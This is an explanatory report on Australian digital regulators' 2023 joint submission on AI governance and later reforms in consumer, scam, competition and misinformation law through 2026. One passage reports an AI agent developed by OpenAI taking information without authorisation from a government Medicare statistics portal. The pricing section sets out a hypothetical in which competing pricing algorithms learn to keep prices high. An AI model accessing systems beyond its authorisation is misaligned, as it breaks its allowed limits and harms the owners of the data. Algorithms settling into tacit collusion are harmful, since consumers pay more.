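# The Digital Platform Regulators Forum's 2023 submission on safe and responsible AI in Australia

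## Who the regulators were and what they asked the government to do

In July 2023 four Australian regulators sent the federal government a joint submission on artificial intelligence. They were responding to "Safe and responsible AI in Australia", a discussion paper in which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources asked the public how the country should govern AI. The regulators wrote as the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG), through which they coordinate their work on search engines, social media, online marketplaces and similar services. They explained how consumer, competition, media, privacy and online safety laws already applied to AI and where those laws fell short, and asked the government to strengthen them before considering a separate regime for AI.

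The government proposed binding rules for high-risk AI in 2024, dropped them in 2025 in favour of existing law, and in November 2026 announced plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator.

### The forum and its members

The four regulators formed DP-REG in March 2022 to formalise their existing cooperation. The head of each regulator signed the 2023 submission.

| Regulator | Remit | Signatory in 2023 |
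|---|---|---|
| Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) | Enforces competition and consumer law | Gina Cass-Gottlieb |
| Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) | Regulates broadcasting, telecommunications and some online content | Nerida O'Loughlin |
| eSafety Commissioner (eSafety) | Administers the Online Safety Act 2021 | Julie Inman Grant |
| Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) | Regulates the handling of personal information under the Privacy Act 1988, and freedom of information | Angelene Falk |

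DP-REG has no legal powers of its own. If the ACCC and eSafety are both concerned about the same chatbot, each has to act under its own statute, but they can use the forum to share information and avoid undermining each other's work. Britain and the Netherlands have similar bodies.

By mid-2023 the members had made generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) a priority for the coming year, and their technology working group was preparing a paper on large language models, which generate text. DP-REG published that paper in November 2023, along with a literature review on the harms of algorithms. In September 2024 it published another paper on models that also generate images, audio and video.

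### The discussion paper and the submission

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources issued its discussion paper on 1 June 2023 and accepted submissions until 4 August. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) restated the paper's basic question as whether Australia had the right governance arrangements for developing and using AI safely and responsibly. The department outlined a risk-based approach, in which duties grow with the harm a system could do, and gave surgical robots and self-driving cars as examples of high risk. It also asked whether such an approach should be voluntary or compulsory. It received over 500 submissions, more than a fifth of them from individuals, and heard from 345 people at virtual town halls and over 200 at roundtables.

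The regulators finished their submission in July and announced it on 11 September (DP-REG, 2023). Their stated purpose was to describe how they were working together on AI and how their regulatory frameworks currently applied to it. After a short account of the forum, they covered consumer protection and competition, media and the information environment, privacy, and online safety, in that order. Most of the document therefore describes the law as it stood, and the central request to the government takes up a single sentence.

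DP-REG agreed with the discussion paper that any response to AI's risks should start by considering how far existing frameworks already provide safeguards, and it based that request on this premise. Where this exercise turned up gaps, the regulators wrote, the government should first consider how to strengthen the existing frameworks, including through reforms already in progress. (At the time, the government was weighing changes to privacy, consumer and misinformation law, and had announced a review of the Online Safety Act.) It should consider creating a separate regime for AI only after that. Coordination among the members and with the rest of government would therefore be crucial, the regulators wrote.

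The regulators' position can fairly be called "existing law first", since they ranked a separate AI regime last but did not rule it out. eSafety's part of the submission even called for oversight before companies release a product. The regulators did not specify how long a gap should stay open, or how many reform bills have to stall, before the government turns to the last option, so a minister could follow their sequence faithfully without ever reaching it.

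The joint passages also give little reason for the order. The closest they come is in the privacy part, where the regulators defended technology-neutral law, which governs conduct or outcomes whatever technology people use. They wrote that detailed rules for one technology are comparatively rigid and can accidentally miss organisations that the drafters meant to cover. This is a decent argument against over-specific AI rules but a weaker one for the order, because general law can be too vague for a business to tell what it requires of an AI product. The ACCC conceded something like this in the same document when it noted that how consumer law applies to AI products could be clearer.

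### Two problems that no single law would fix

The regulators first raised two shared difficulties. One was access to evidence. A regulator investigating a company may need its algorithms, source code and other technical material, which the company may keep in another country. Regulators already had trouble using their investigative powers to get this material, and they expected wider use of AI to expose the problem further. They gave this only a sentence, but it matters a good deal to the approach of relying on existing law first, because that approach depends on enforcement. Even when a technology-neutral duty applies to an AI system, a regulator that can't see how the system works may be unable to prove a breach.

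The other difficulty was machine-written submissions. Australian agencies routinely invite public comment before they make rules, and generative AI lets one person produce a large volume of submissions, each worded differently. Staff would have to read them all, instead of grouping them and reading one as they can with copies of a form letter. The regulators feared that this would strain their staff and make it harder to consider comments sent in good faith. They offered thin evidence, citing a January 2023 commentary from an American research centre and no Australian case, and they proposed no remedy for either problem.

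### How the position compared with others

DP-REG's preference was close to industry's. The Australian Government reported that industry groups mostly wanted to strengthen existing laws through amendments or guidance, while academics and consumer organisations more often wanted fresh legislation or a dedicated AI Act, which the European Union, Canada and Korea were then pursuing. Almost all submitters wanted the government to act on AI's harms, and they broadly agreed that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough for systems capable of causing harm.

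The best argument for relying on existing law is that a general AI Act would duplicate it. National Australia Bank, one of the submitters in a survey by the law firm HSF Kramer, argued that privacy law and financial services regulation could deal with emerging AI risks in those fields, and that AI-specific rules should only fill gaps. A bank that uses AI to assess loans, for example, already answers to a privacy regulator and a financial regulator, and a general AI Act would add another set of duties covering the same decision. The Law Council of Australia, the legal profession's national body, also opposed a comprehensive AI Act in its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, but said that the risks justified a strengthened and precautionary approach where existing law proved insufficient, including new targeted legislation where necessary.

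By contrast, Reset Tech Australia's *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* urged the government to avoid voluntary and co-regulatory models, which the group considered ineffective. Australian digital regulation relies heavily on co-regulation, in which industry typically drafts rules for a regulator to approve. Reset also wanted regulators or legislators to write strict criteria for risk levels, since companies would otherwise have a reason to understate their risks. If Reset was right, strengthening existing frameworks would mean changing how some of them work, as well as extending them to AI.

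The fullest argument for a statute came from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, whose position overlapped heavily with DP-REG's. Davis, Farthing and Santow (2023), in *Discussion Paper, ‘Safe and responsible AI in Australia’*, took technology-neutral law as the default, asked for an analysis of legal gaps in the areas of greatest risk, and wanted the government to prioritise reforms that earlier reviews had already recommended. They wanted an Australian AI Act to serve as a framework, but rejected a single law containing every obligation on AI and did not want to copy the European text. The Act would amend other laws, define key terms (such as what counts as "reasons" when AI has informed a decision), create an independent AI Commissioner to advise regulators, and let the minister make and update detailed rules without going back to Parliament each time.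 They also raised the possibility of giving existing regulators stronger powers to obtain information about how AI systems operate, which is directly relevant to DP-REG's problem with access.

So the institute and the regulators disagreed mainly about timing. DP-REG would consider AI legislation after existing law was repaired, whereas the institute saw an AI Act as the way to repair it. Davis and colleagues complained that government and industry had relied on ethical guidance for years instead of filling known gaps, and DP-REG's sequence does little to answer that complaint because it has no deadline. At least part of the industry also supported new rules. OpenAI recommended registration and licensing requirements for future generations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products, and encouraged voluntary commitments in the meantime.

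### The mandatory guardrails, proposed and dropped

In its interim response in January 2024, the government drew on both positions. Consistent with relying on existing law first, it noted that submitters had identified at least ten existing legislative frameworks that might need updating or clarification, and it pointed to reforms already under way in privacy, online safety, misinformation and consumer law. But it also found that existing laws did not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occurred. It undertook to consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk settings, where harm can be difficult or impossible to reverse, and left open whether to put them in amended laws or a new statute.

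The finding about prevention exposed a weakness in the regulators' approach, because a law can apply to AI without preventing harm. A regulator can penalise a company for a misleading chatbot once people have relied on it, but it usually needs a different kind of rule to make the company test the chatbot beforehand. Lawyers call this ex ante regulation, meaning rules that a company must meet before harm occurs, often before it releases a product.

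In September 2024 the department set out such rules in a proposals paper. These "mandatory guardrails" would apply to those who develop or deploy high-risk AI, and the department offered three ways to legislate them. Parliament could add the guardrails to each existing regime separately. It could pass a framework law with common definitions and duties, then amend existing laws so that existing regulators could enforce them. Or it could pass one AI Act for the whole economy.

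DP-REG replied in October 2024 and supported the framework law in principle. It took no joint view of the guardrails, leaving members to comment individually. It argued mainly against the economy-wide AI Act, for three reasons. AI changes quickly and unpredictably, so a law about the technology might fail to keep up. A standalone AI regulator might duplicate existing work, for instance by demanding transparency reports from platforms that already had to report to a DP-REG member. And people might struggle to complain to an AI regulator, because they often don't know when or whether a company used AI in a decision about them.

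The point about complaints is the most persuasive of these. Someone refused a loan knows about the refusal and can complain to a body responsible for lending without first finding out what software the lender used. The worry about obsolescence applies less to a short Act with rules that a minister can update, which is roughly what the Human Technology Institute had proposed. Duplication is a real drawback, though it depends on how Parliament divides the work.

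In October 2024, the regulators backed new AI legislation, provided that it worked through Australia's existing regulators and each expert regulator kept enforcing the rules in its own field. Their other conditions were broad common definitions, a clear scope, fewer barriers to sharing information, better technical skills in those agencies, and a way to direct complaints to the right body. Their support for new legislation was a noticeable change from July 2023, when they had wanted the government to exhaust existing frameworks before considering a separate regime.

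The government chose none of the three options. Its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 dropped the mandatory guardrails. *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, kept established laws as "the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks". Agencies and regulators would stay responsible for AI harms in their own domains, and a new AI Safety Institute would monitor and test the technology and share its findings with them. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the government promised A$29.9 million to launch the institute in early 2026.

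The plan's supporters included the Group of Eight research universities and the Australian Council of Trade Unions. Jose (2025), in *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules*, quoted one critic, Niusha Shafiabady of the Australian Catholic University, who saw "critical gaps in accountability, sovereignty, sustainability, and democratic oversight". Rosie Evans, a senior investigator at the ACCC, a DP-REG member, had already raised a more specific objection in March 2025. She wrote for the IAPP that Australia's voluntary standard and guidance did not provide the legal certainty that regulation would, and that the government might struggle to get the coherence it wanted without an enforceable regime specifically for AI.

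The plan's wording is close to the regulators', but that does not show that their submission influenced it. There were many other possible influences. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had recommended AI regulation only as a last resort. Industry had asked for much the same in 2023, the government said that feedback on the guardrails had helped to form the plan, and both the European Union and the United States were considering loosening their own rules. By the time of the plan, DP-REG had also publicly supported a framework law, which the plan left out. The plan was closer to what the regulators wrote in July 2023 than to what they wrote in October 2024.

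### A second change of direction in 2026

The government started adding to the plan's approach after about seven months. On 15 July 2026, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, ministers announced a set of Australian Standards for AI. Sinha and Maguire (2026) reported in *Australian PM announces national AI framework, legislation expected in 2027* that the ministers intended to introduce legislation for the standards in early 2027.

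Five days later another group of ministers published the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. There were five:

- a Digital Duty of Care, which would make AI companies build in safety and deal with potential harm proactively
- consultation on a second round of privacy reform
- AI safety at work, through an existing forum on AI and employment
- options in consumer law for risks such as retail surveillance pricing and AI agents that shop for people
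- a framework for automated decisions within federal agencies

Three of the five commitments (the duty of care, privacy and consumer law) fall within the remits of DP-REG's members and build on existing regimes, as the regulators had asked in 2023. But ministers promised to legislate only for the duty of care. They were consulting on privacy and would "examine options" on consumer law. Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*, welcomed the renewed energy but asked whether the plan was coherent. The question is reasonable, because almost every item in the package has a different minister in charge.

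A later incident tested the idea of starting with existing law, an approach that begins by asking what current law covers. On 18 June 2026 an AI agent developed by OpenAI took information without authorisation from a government statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The company did not tell the government until September. The Prime Minister said the direct damage was minor, but the Associated Press reported in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026) that it was not clear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

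On 10 November the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for an AI safety regulator to enforce the standards against companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable models. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists requirements that include maintaining security controls throughout development and deployment, reporting cybersecurity incidents to the government and permitting independent assessment of models. The AI Safety Institute would assess the models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, including one to consider criminal law reform, possibly with an offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct.

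This is at least a narrow version of the separate regime that DP-REG had put last. It would apply to frontier developers and leave the ACCC, ACMA, eSafety and the OAIC to deal with everyone else who uses AI. It might also ease the regulators' old problem of access, because a foreign developer would have to let independent assessors examine its models to operate in Australia. But the assessors would be part of the AI Safety Institute, so the four regulators would benefit only as far as the institute shared its findings. None of this was law in early December 2026, and legislation was not due until 2027.

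By then the regulators had strengthened their arrangements for working together. In June 2025 the ACCC recommended that the government endorse DP-REG as a permanent forum, and between 28 May and 2 June 2026 the heads of the four agencies signed DP-REG's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026). Under it, a member may share information if this could help another member regulate digital platforms, no law prevents it, and the recipient has agreed to receive it. Members can also second staff to one another, train together and explore joint action. The memorandum creates no binding obligations. A member can generally decline a request for any reason, and any member can leave on 14 days' notice. The memorandum does not mention AI, and it gives no regulator a new power to obtain code from abroad.

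## Consumer protection and competition

The ACCC had the easiest case for using existing law, because the Australian Consumer Law (ACL) covers nearly everything businesses sell to the public, and its main bans depend on what a business does to its customers, whatever tools it uses. Most of the gaps DP-REG listed in this part of the submission were older than generative AI. The ACCC had been asking for many of the remedies since at least September 2022, when it published an interim report of its Digital Platform Services Inquiry, a five-year study of search engines, app stores, online marketplaces and similar services.

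### False chatbot answers and exaggerated claims

The ACL prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct, and false or misleading representations. DP-REG saw two ways AI could lead to breaches. Large language models produce false statements in an authoritative tone, which can mislead people deciding what to buy. Excitement about AI also tempts companies to exaggerate what their software can do, or to claim that it uses AI when it doesn't.

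Exaggerated claims about AI are the simpler problem. In a hypothetical example, if a company advertises a heater as AI-powered when it runs on an ordinary timer, the ACCC can compare the claim with the product, as it would with any other advertisement.

A business can't escape liability for a false chatbot answer, such as an invented refund policy, just because nobody at the company wrote or meant it. The ban on misleading conduct doesn't depend on fault, and according to the Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025), a business can breach it while acting honestly and reasonably. The ACCC had already won penalties in 2022 against Trivago, a hotel comparison site, over misleading representations that came from an algorithm.

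Some people Treasury consulted objected that this would deter businesses, especially small ones, from adopting AI, since they can't predict when a chatbot will "hallucinate" (generate something false). Treasury replied that a business has to make sure its technology is fit for purpose, and that a small business might recover its losses. If a shop pays a large supplier $1,000 a month for a chatbot, the ACL treats the shop as a consumer, because its consumer guarantees also cover most business purchases under $100,000. The shop would still be liable to its own customers, but it could seek a remedy from the supplier if the chatbot's malfunction breached the guarantee of fitness for purpose. This is a fair answer in principle, though a small shop may struggle to enforce the guarantee against a large software company.

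The law is weaker when a chatbot leaves information out. A retailer's chatbot that recommends appliances doesn't necessarily mislead customers by failing to mention a lower price at another shop, but it might if the retailer had let them believe that the chatbot compared prices everywhere.

Consumers can also have trouble proving their claims. Someone who wants a refund for a faulty product only has to show that it malfunctioned, but someone who sues over a large loss has to prove that the malfunction caused it, and the company may hold the technical information needed to do so. A draft European directive proposed that courts presume this link in some circumstances. The Australian Treasury found too little evidence that Australia needed a similar presumption.

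Financial products fall outside the ACL. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) enforces similar bans for them under the ASIC Act 2001, so if a bank's chatbot misdescribes a loan, the case goes to ASIC rather than the ACCC. The two sets of rules mirror each other, so customers should get much the same protection. But an improvement to one set doesn't automatically apply to the other, and Treasury left the financial rules out of its AI review.

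### Making the law clearer for software

The review also addressed the ACCC's complaint that the ACL could be clearer about digital products. The ACL divides what people buy into goods and services and gives buyers different rights for each. For example, goods must be of acceptable quality, while services must be provided with due care and skill. Only manufacturers of goods face the ACL's special liability for safety defects. Computer software counts as a good, and in a 2016 case against Valve, a video game company, the Federal Court confirmed that this includes software supplied online. Other data bundled with the software may not count. Few buyers of an AI product could work out their rights from these distinctions.

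Software updates create another difficulty, and DP-REG gave the example of a smart home system that becomes unsafe after an update. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that a safety defect did not exist when it supplied the product. This defence suits products that don't change after sale, but a manufacturer can introduce a defect into a smart device through a later update.

The Australian Treasury suggested technical changes to that defence, clearer definitions of "goods" and "manufacturer", and better guidance. It advised against a separate legal category for digital products, like Britain's, partly because devices that combine hardware and software would still be hard to classify. Overall, it found the ACL "generally well adapted" to AI.

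The government responded on 3 October 2025 in the Australian Treasury's *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025). It described the suggestions as "a handful of minor changes" and committed to consulting the states and making progress on them "when appropriate", but gave no date.

The finance industry had told the review that no AI-specific amendment was needed, as AFIA's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* records. CHOICE, a consumer organisation, argues that people remain vulnerable to AI because governments have not broadened the ACL's protections. The industry's argument is stronger on misleading conduct, since the existing ban already applies. Whether existing law covers psychological harm is less clear. Some people told the review that chatbots or AI characters might encourage users to harm themselves, and the statutory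 definition of personal injury excludes mental impairment short of a recognised psychiatric illness. Treasury thought a claim might still succeed in the right case, but no court had yet applied the rules on safety defects to psychological harm.

Treasury also concluded that AI did not require specific changes to the ACCC's powers, although the regulators had warned in 2023 that they already had trouble getting access to algorithms and code.

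### Scams on digital platforms

In 2023 an industry code enforced by ACMA required telecommunications companies to identify, trace and block scam calls and texts. No specific law required digital platforms or internet messaging services to do the same. A criminal who used AI to imitate a bank might therefore have a text blocked, but could send the same message through an app that had no duty to block it.

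DP-REG expected generative AI to make scams and fake reviews more common and more convincing, but also thought AI could help detect scams. ANAO, the national audit office, cites an ACCC figure of at least $2.03 billion in scam losses in 2024, from 494,732 reported scams, but does not separate out those that involved AI.

In 2022, the ACCC proposed requiring platforms to act on reports of scams, fake reviews and harmful apps, verify certain business users and resolve disputes, with an independent ombuds scheme for complaints they failed to settle. In February 2025, Parliament passed a broader scheme for scams, the Scams Prevention Framework. It requires businesses in designated sectors to have governance arrangements against scams, report them, and take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt them. They must also give victims a way to complain. The definition of a scam depends on deception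 and likely loss, so it applies whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

The government brought banks, telecommunications companies and some digital platforms under the framework in May 2026. ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework* says most of their duties start on 31 March 2027, with more to follow by the end of that year. As of December 2026, the main duty that already applied to platforms was to join the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), which will hear victims' complaints, by 1 September. ANAO had expected the sectors' obligations to begin by mid-2026. On the current timetable, the gap will have lasted more than three and a half years after the regulators described it.

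The framework also covers fewer kinds of platform than the ACCC wanted. The ACCC's scam proposals included app stores and online marketplaces, according to Allens' *Consumer law reform*. The government designated social media, instant messaging and advertising on search engines, according to the Australian Treasury's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—SPF Codes) Instrument 2026* (2026), and its draft rules would exempt platforms with too little revenue or too few Australian users. Ministers said in the Australian Treasury's *Albanese Government steps up industry protections to stop scams* (2026) that they would not hesitate to add sectors. The ACL's general ban on misleading conduct is still the main protection against fake reviews.

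Sector codes, which the Treasury issued in draft in May 2026, will set out the detailed duties. Whether a company took reasonable steps will depend mainly on whether it followed its code, but the codes set only a minimum, so a large bank or platform may have to do more. Companies will face penalties of up to $50 million per breach, according to Gilbert + Tobin (2026), and victims will be able to sue for damages.

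Compensation is the most contested part, because one scam can pass through several companies. Suppose someone sees a deepfake advertisement on social media and transfers $9,000 to the scammer. If the platform and the bank both breached their duties, each would normally pay $4,500 under the government's proposal. The split could be unequal only in exceptional circumstances, such as when the companies all agreed that one of them had played a bigger part. HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) adds that companies outside the framework would not count in the calculation, so if the advertisement had appeared on an online marketplace, the bank could not have made the marketplace pay a share. The government also proposed that companies automatically reimburse verified losses below $3,000.

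An equal split is crude, and a bank could fairly complain about paying as much as the platform that took money for the advertisement. But without it, a victim would have to wait while the companies argued about percentages, and investigating a small loss can cost more than refunding it.

### Unfair practices that don't mislead

Some sales tactics harm consumers without involving false statements. For example, a subscription service's chatbot might answer every request to cancel with another question or offer until the customer gives up. Each message might be accurate, which makes misleading conduct hard to prove, and the ACL's ban on unconscionable conduct has a high threshold. For this reason, the ACCC had recommended an economy-wide ban on unfair trading practices. The Consumer Policy Research Centre (CPRC) called for the same ban in its own response to the 2023 discussion paper.

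Parliament passed the ban on 2 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The Parliamentary Library's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026) sets out the test in the new section 28B of the ACL. A business breaches it if its conduct:

- manipulates a consumer, or unreasonably distorts the environment in which the consumer makes a decision; and
- causes the consumer detriment, financial or otherwise, or is likely to.

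The imaginary chatbot would probably fail the test, because a business can fail it without being dishonest and detriment can include wasted time. The government aimed the ban partly at "dark patterns", website and app designs that push people into choices they didn't intend. The same bill added rules on subscriptions and hidden fees.

Business groups doubted that Australia needed these changes. A committee of the Law Council of Australia suggested that existing law might already cover the practices, and banks warned of duplication because they are already subject to several financial statutes. The Australian Industry Group, an employers' association, thought "manipulation" and "wasted time" were so vague that a court might rule against ordinary marketing, such as a message that an offer ends soon. The government's explanatory material partly addresses this concern, as it states that manipulation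 does not include legitimate or generally accepted sales practices. Courts also already consider distress and other non-financial harm under other parts of the Australian Consumer Law.

Consumer groups had the opposite complaint. They pointed out that the bill never plainly says that businesses must not act unfairly, and that it focuses on the sale more than on problems people have afterwards. Mallesons' *New ACL obligations* (2026) notes that Parliament made no changes.

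The new general ban protects only individual consumers. The government said in the Australian Treasury's *Unfair trading tricks and traps to be banned* (2026) that it was consulting on protection for small businesses and working with ASIC and the states to explore closer alignment in financial services. For now, the ban will cover a streaming service's chatbot but not a bank's, because the ACL and the financial rules are separate.

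### No general duty to sell safe products

No general law in Australia prohibits selling unsafe products, though most people probably assume one does. The ACL instead relies on bans and mandatory standards for particular products, recalls, and liability once a defect has hurt someone. The ACCC wanted an explicit duty to supply safe products and services, whether or not AI was involved, and DP-REG repeated the request in 2023.

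A general duty would matter for AI because regulators write product standards one category at a time. An AI toy could be dangerous in a way that no existing standard covers, and a minister would then have to make a new standard or order a recall. The Australian Treasury played down the problem in 2025. It noted that the minister can already recall any consumer good that may injure someone, and most of those it consulted opposed a mandatory standard for AI products at that stage. But it said that a compulsory recall takes a lot of resources and suits only the most serious cases. No minister had ever ordered one over a risk of psychological injury.

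Pressure for reform came mainly from concerns about ordinary goods. In June 2026, the consumer organisation CHOICE complained in *Delivering danger* about dangerous products on online marketplaces and called for an overarching safety law. On 1 September, the ACCC agreed that the law had gaps. PPC Land's *ACCC declines to probe marketplace sellers CHOICE flagged in complaint* (2026) reports that the regulator wouldn't investigate the specific examples because it considered law reform the better answer. The ACCC has particular difficulty when the seller is overseas and the marketplace is not the direct supplier. In May, however, it had sued Amazon's Australian business over battery warnings on children's backpacks, the first time it had taken an online marketplace to court over mandatory safety standards.

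By then the government had given the Treasury the job of strengthening the product safety framework, which it announced in the 2026–27 Budget, according to Mallesons' *Australia's product safety laws play catch up with online marketplaces* (2026). The work covers injury reporting, penalties and duties for online marketplaces, and consumer affairs ministers have prioritised a wider review that includes general safety protections. When the ACCC replied to CHOICE in September, there was no draft law or timetable. The ACCC's language had also softened since 2023, when it recommended an explicit duty, and it now supported "exploring options" for general safety protections.

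### Data and the power of large platforms

A dominant company can harm its rivals, and eventually its customers, without misleading anyone. DP-REG's first concern was access to data. Developers of general language models can find training material in open digital libraries, but a company with unusual or valuable data may have an incentive to keep others from using it. Reddit had announced that it would charge for automated access to its public posts, to stop companies from training models on them. Twitter had blocked readers without an account, and had ended OpenAI's access to its data because it considered the payment too low.

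These examples show that the companies controlled access to their data, but not that they wanted to weaken a competitor. A website can have good reasons to charge for its data. The effect on competition depends on whether other developers can get comparable data elsewhere, which the regulators did not examine.

The regulators were also concerned that large platforms could use their existing customers to win the market for AI. They could do this through self-preferencing, where a platform favours its own product over those of rivals that depend on it, for example in search results, or through tying, where a customer has to take one product to get another. Both can look very similar to useful integration. The regulators cited Microsoft's addition of ChatGPT to its Bing search engine as an example of innovation, but a dominant search engine that built in its own chatbot might shut out every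 competing chatbot. The regulators also expected AI to make self-preferencing and tying more effective and harder to detect.

The ACCC proposed a separate code for each type of service, which would bind designated platforms that had the ability and incentive to behave anti-competitively. This is ex ante regulation, so it could forbid an integration that customers would have liked. Limiting the codes to a few powerful companies reduces that risk. "Existing law first" still left considerable room for new rules, since the ACCC could ask for an entirely new platform regime as long as it wasn't specific to AI.

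In the inquiry's final report, published in June 2025, the ACCC renewed its calls for an unfair trading ban and an external body to resolve disputes with platforms. Gina Cass-Gottlieb, who chairs the ACCC, said that digital platforms had created harms that "our current competition and consumer laws cannot adequately address". Parliament has since passed the ban, and AFCA will handle disputes about scams. The law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2025) notes that the report also discussed emerging competition issues in generative AI and cloud computing.

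The competition regime has fared worse. Opposition spokespeople had urged the government to act on the ACCC's 2022 report within weeks of its release, so a lack of opposition interest doesn't seem to explain the delay. When the Australian Treasury listed the government's consumer and competition reforms in July 2026, it mentioned supermarket price gouging, higher penalties and non-compete clauses, but no regime for digital platforms.

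### Pricing software that learns to collude

Firms in a cartel can use algorithms to coordinate prices across thousands of products or to hide their collusion, but their agreement to fix prices is illegal whether or not they use them. DP-REG also raised the possibility that competing algorithms could learn to charge high prices without any agreement, which it thought was probably legal.

An invented example shows how it could happen. Two online sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them $6 a unit, and each uses software to set its price in every round of trading. If both charge $10, each sells 50 units and earns $200 a round. If both charge $14, each sells only 40 units but earns $320. Either seller could then drop to $13, take all the customers, sell 85 units and earn $595 in that round. The rival's software would respond by cutting its price to $10, and from the next round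 on both would charge $10 and earn $200 each.

| Rounds | Total profit from staying at $14 | Total profit from undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $320 | $595 |
| 2 | $640 | $795 |
| 3 | $960 | $995 |
| 4 | $1,280 | $1,195 |

Undercutting is more profitable for three rounds and less profitable from the fourth round on. If both programs are designed to maximize long-term profit, they can learn this by trial and error and settle at $14. Their customers then pay $4 more per unit.

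The profit from undercutting depends heavily on how quickly the rival retaliates. If the rival took two rounds to react, the undercutting seller would earn $595 twice and stay ahead until the seventh round. Software that checks prices constantly removes most of the advantage of undercutting, which is one reason to expect the problem to be worse with algorithms than with human managers.

Cartel law depends on an agreement or similar contact between competitors. In this example, the owners have never spoken, and their programs exchange no messages and respond only to public prices. The owners may not know that their software has developed a strategy. An investigator could obtain all the code and emails and still find no agreement.

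The regulators cited a report by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, but no Australian case, so they did not establish how common this was. They also proposed no remedy. A good one is hard to design because a law against charging the same high price as a rival would also apply to shops that watch each other's prices or face the same rise in costs.

The reforms to consumer and platform law would do little about it. Section 28B applies only if a consumer is manipulated or the environment in which they decide is distorted, and openly displaying a $14 price probably does neither. The ACCC's platform codes would apply only to designated platforms, and these sellers could be too small to be designated. The separate AI consumer safety priorities that ministers published on 20 July 2026 promised to examine options on surveillance pricing, in which a shop uses data about a customer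 to decide what to charge. However, the two sellers in the example charge everyone the same price.

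## Misinformation, news and privacy

ACMA had much less law to apply to AI than the ACCC. It could enforce accuracy rules against television and radio stations, but for social media and search engines it could only oversee a voluntary code against misinformation. The OAIC had more law to apply than ACMA because the Privacy Act already governs most of what a large organisation does with people's information. In their 2023 submission, the regulators devoted much of the media section to the risks of AI and nearly half of the privacy section to defending the way the Privacy Act is written.

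### Rules for broadcasters and a voluntary code for platforms

Broadcasting codes of practice require news to be accurate and impartial, and ACMA confirmed in October 2024 that they apply whether or not a station uses AI. ACMA can therefore act if a television news bulletin includes a quotation invented by a language model. The Australian Press Council expects accuracy from the newspapers and websites in its jurisdiction. ACMA acknowledged that many online news services are subject to neither set of rules.

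DIGI, an association of technology companies, administers the 2021 Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation for digital platforms. ACMA's *Disinformation and misinformation* lists eight signatories: Adobe, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Redbubble, TikTok and Twitch. They promise safeguards against false information, whether people spread it innocently (misinformation) or on purpose (disinformation). ACMA reports on how well the companies keep these promises but can't fine them for breaking one.

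In 2023, during the referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament, X, formerly Twitter, gave users no way to report political misinformation. According to Information Age's *X kicked off misinformation code for serious breach*, a complaints subcommittee upheld a complaint and DIGI removed X from the code. The removal may have embarrassed the company, but it also released X from the commitments it had broken.

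### The risks and benefits DP-REG described

A language model can write large amounts of plausible false text at very little cost. DP-REG cited a May 2023 finding by NewsGuard, which rates news sites, that AI-generated sites with false articles had reached hundreds of thousands of social media followers. Chatbots can also mislead people unintentionally. Australians had begun to rely on chatbots for advice, but the answers were often wrong or incomplete, even when confidently worded.

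The regulators were also worried about recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. These favour whatever keeps people engaged, which can include sensational or false stories. As evidence, DP-REG cited a 2018 MIT study in which false news spread six times as fast as true news on Twitter. This is weak support, because the MIT researchers attributed the difference mainly to people's decisions about what to share. A recommender system could amplify those decisions, but the study didn't measure that.

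Platforms can also use algorithms to filter out false content before it spreads, and DP-REG suggested keeping human moderators for decisions that depend on local, cultural or political context.

### Why the misinformation bill failed

When the regulators wrote their submission, the government was consulting on a draft law to give ACMA powers over misinformation on platforms. The government introduced a revised bill on 12 September 2024. The bill would have required major platforms to publish risk assessments, policies and media literacy plans, whether or not they had signed the voluntary code. ACMA could have made them keep records, including data on how they used AI to enforce their policies. It could also have approved codes or made its own standards where necessary.

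The bill passed the House of Representatives but had no prospect of passing the Senate, where the government lacked a majority. The Coalition, then the main opposition, and the Greens both opposed it. The communications minister, Michelle Rowland, abandoned it in November 2024.

The Coalition objected on free-speech grounds. Its spokesman, David Coleman, called the bill "censorship laws", as ABC News' *Australia withdraws a misinformation bill after critics compare it to censorship* reports. He also argued that platforms would censor content to avoid big fines, according to The Daily Aus' *Federal Government decides to abandon misinformation bill*. His concern about fines is plausible, because a platform risks a penalty if it leaves up too much false content but usually loses very little by deleting a true post, so a cautious company would delete too much.

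Rowland replied in the Australian Government's *Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2024* that the bill kept strong protections for free speech and dealt with platforms' systems and processes. She added that the Coalition had promised similar safeguards when in government. The chair of the Senate committee that examined the bill wrote in the Parliament of Australia's *Chair's Foreword* that some critics objected to claims they had heard about the bill rather than to its contents.

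The focus on systems is a better reply to the point about fines than the Coalition's old promise or the public's confusion, neither of which addresses it. A company would have less reason to fear a penalty over any single post, though it could still set its filters to remove more posts to protect its overall record. The bill would have let users challenge a platform's decisions, which would have helped people whose posts it had wrongly removed, but only if they complained.

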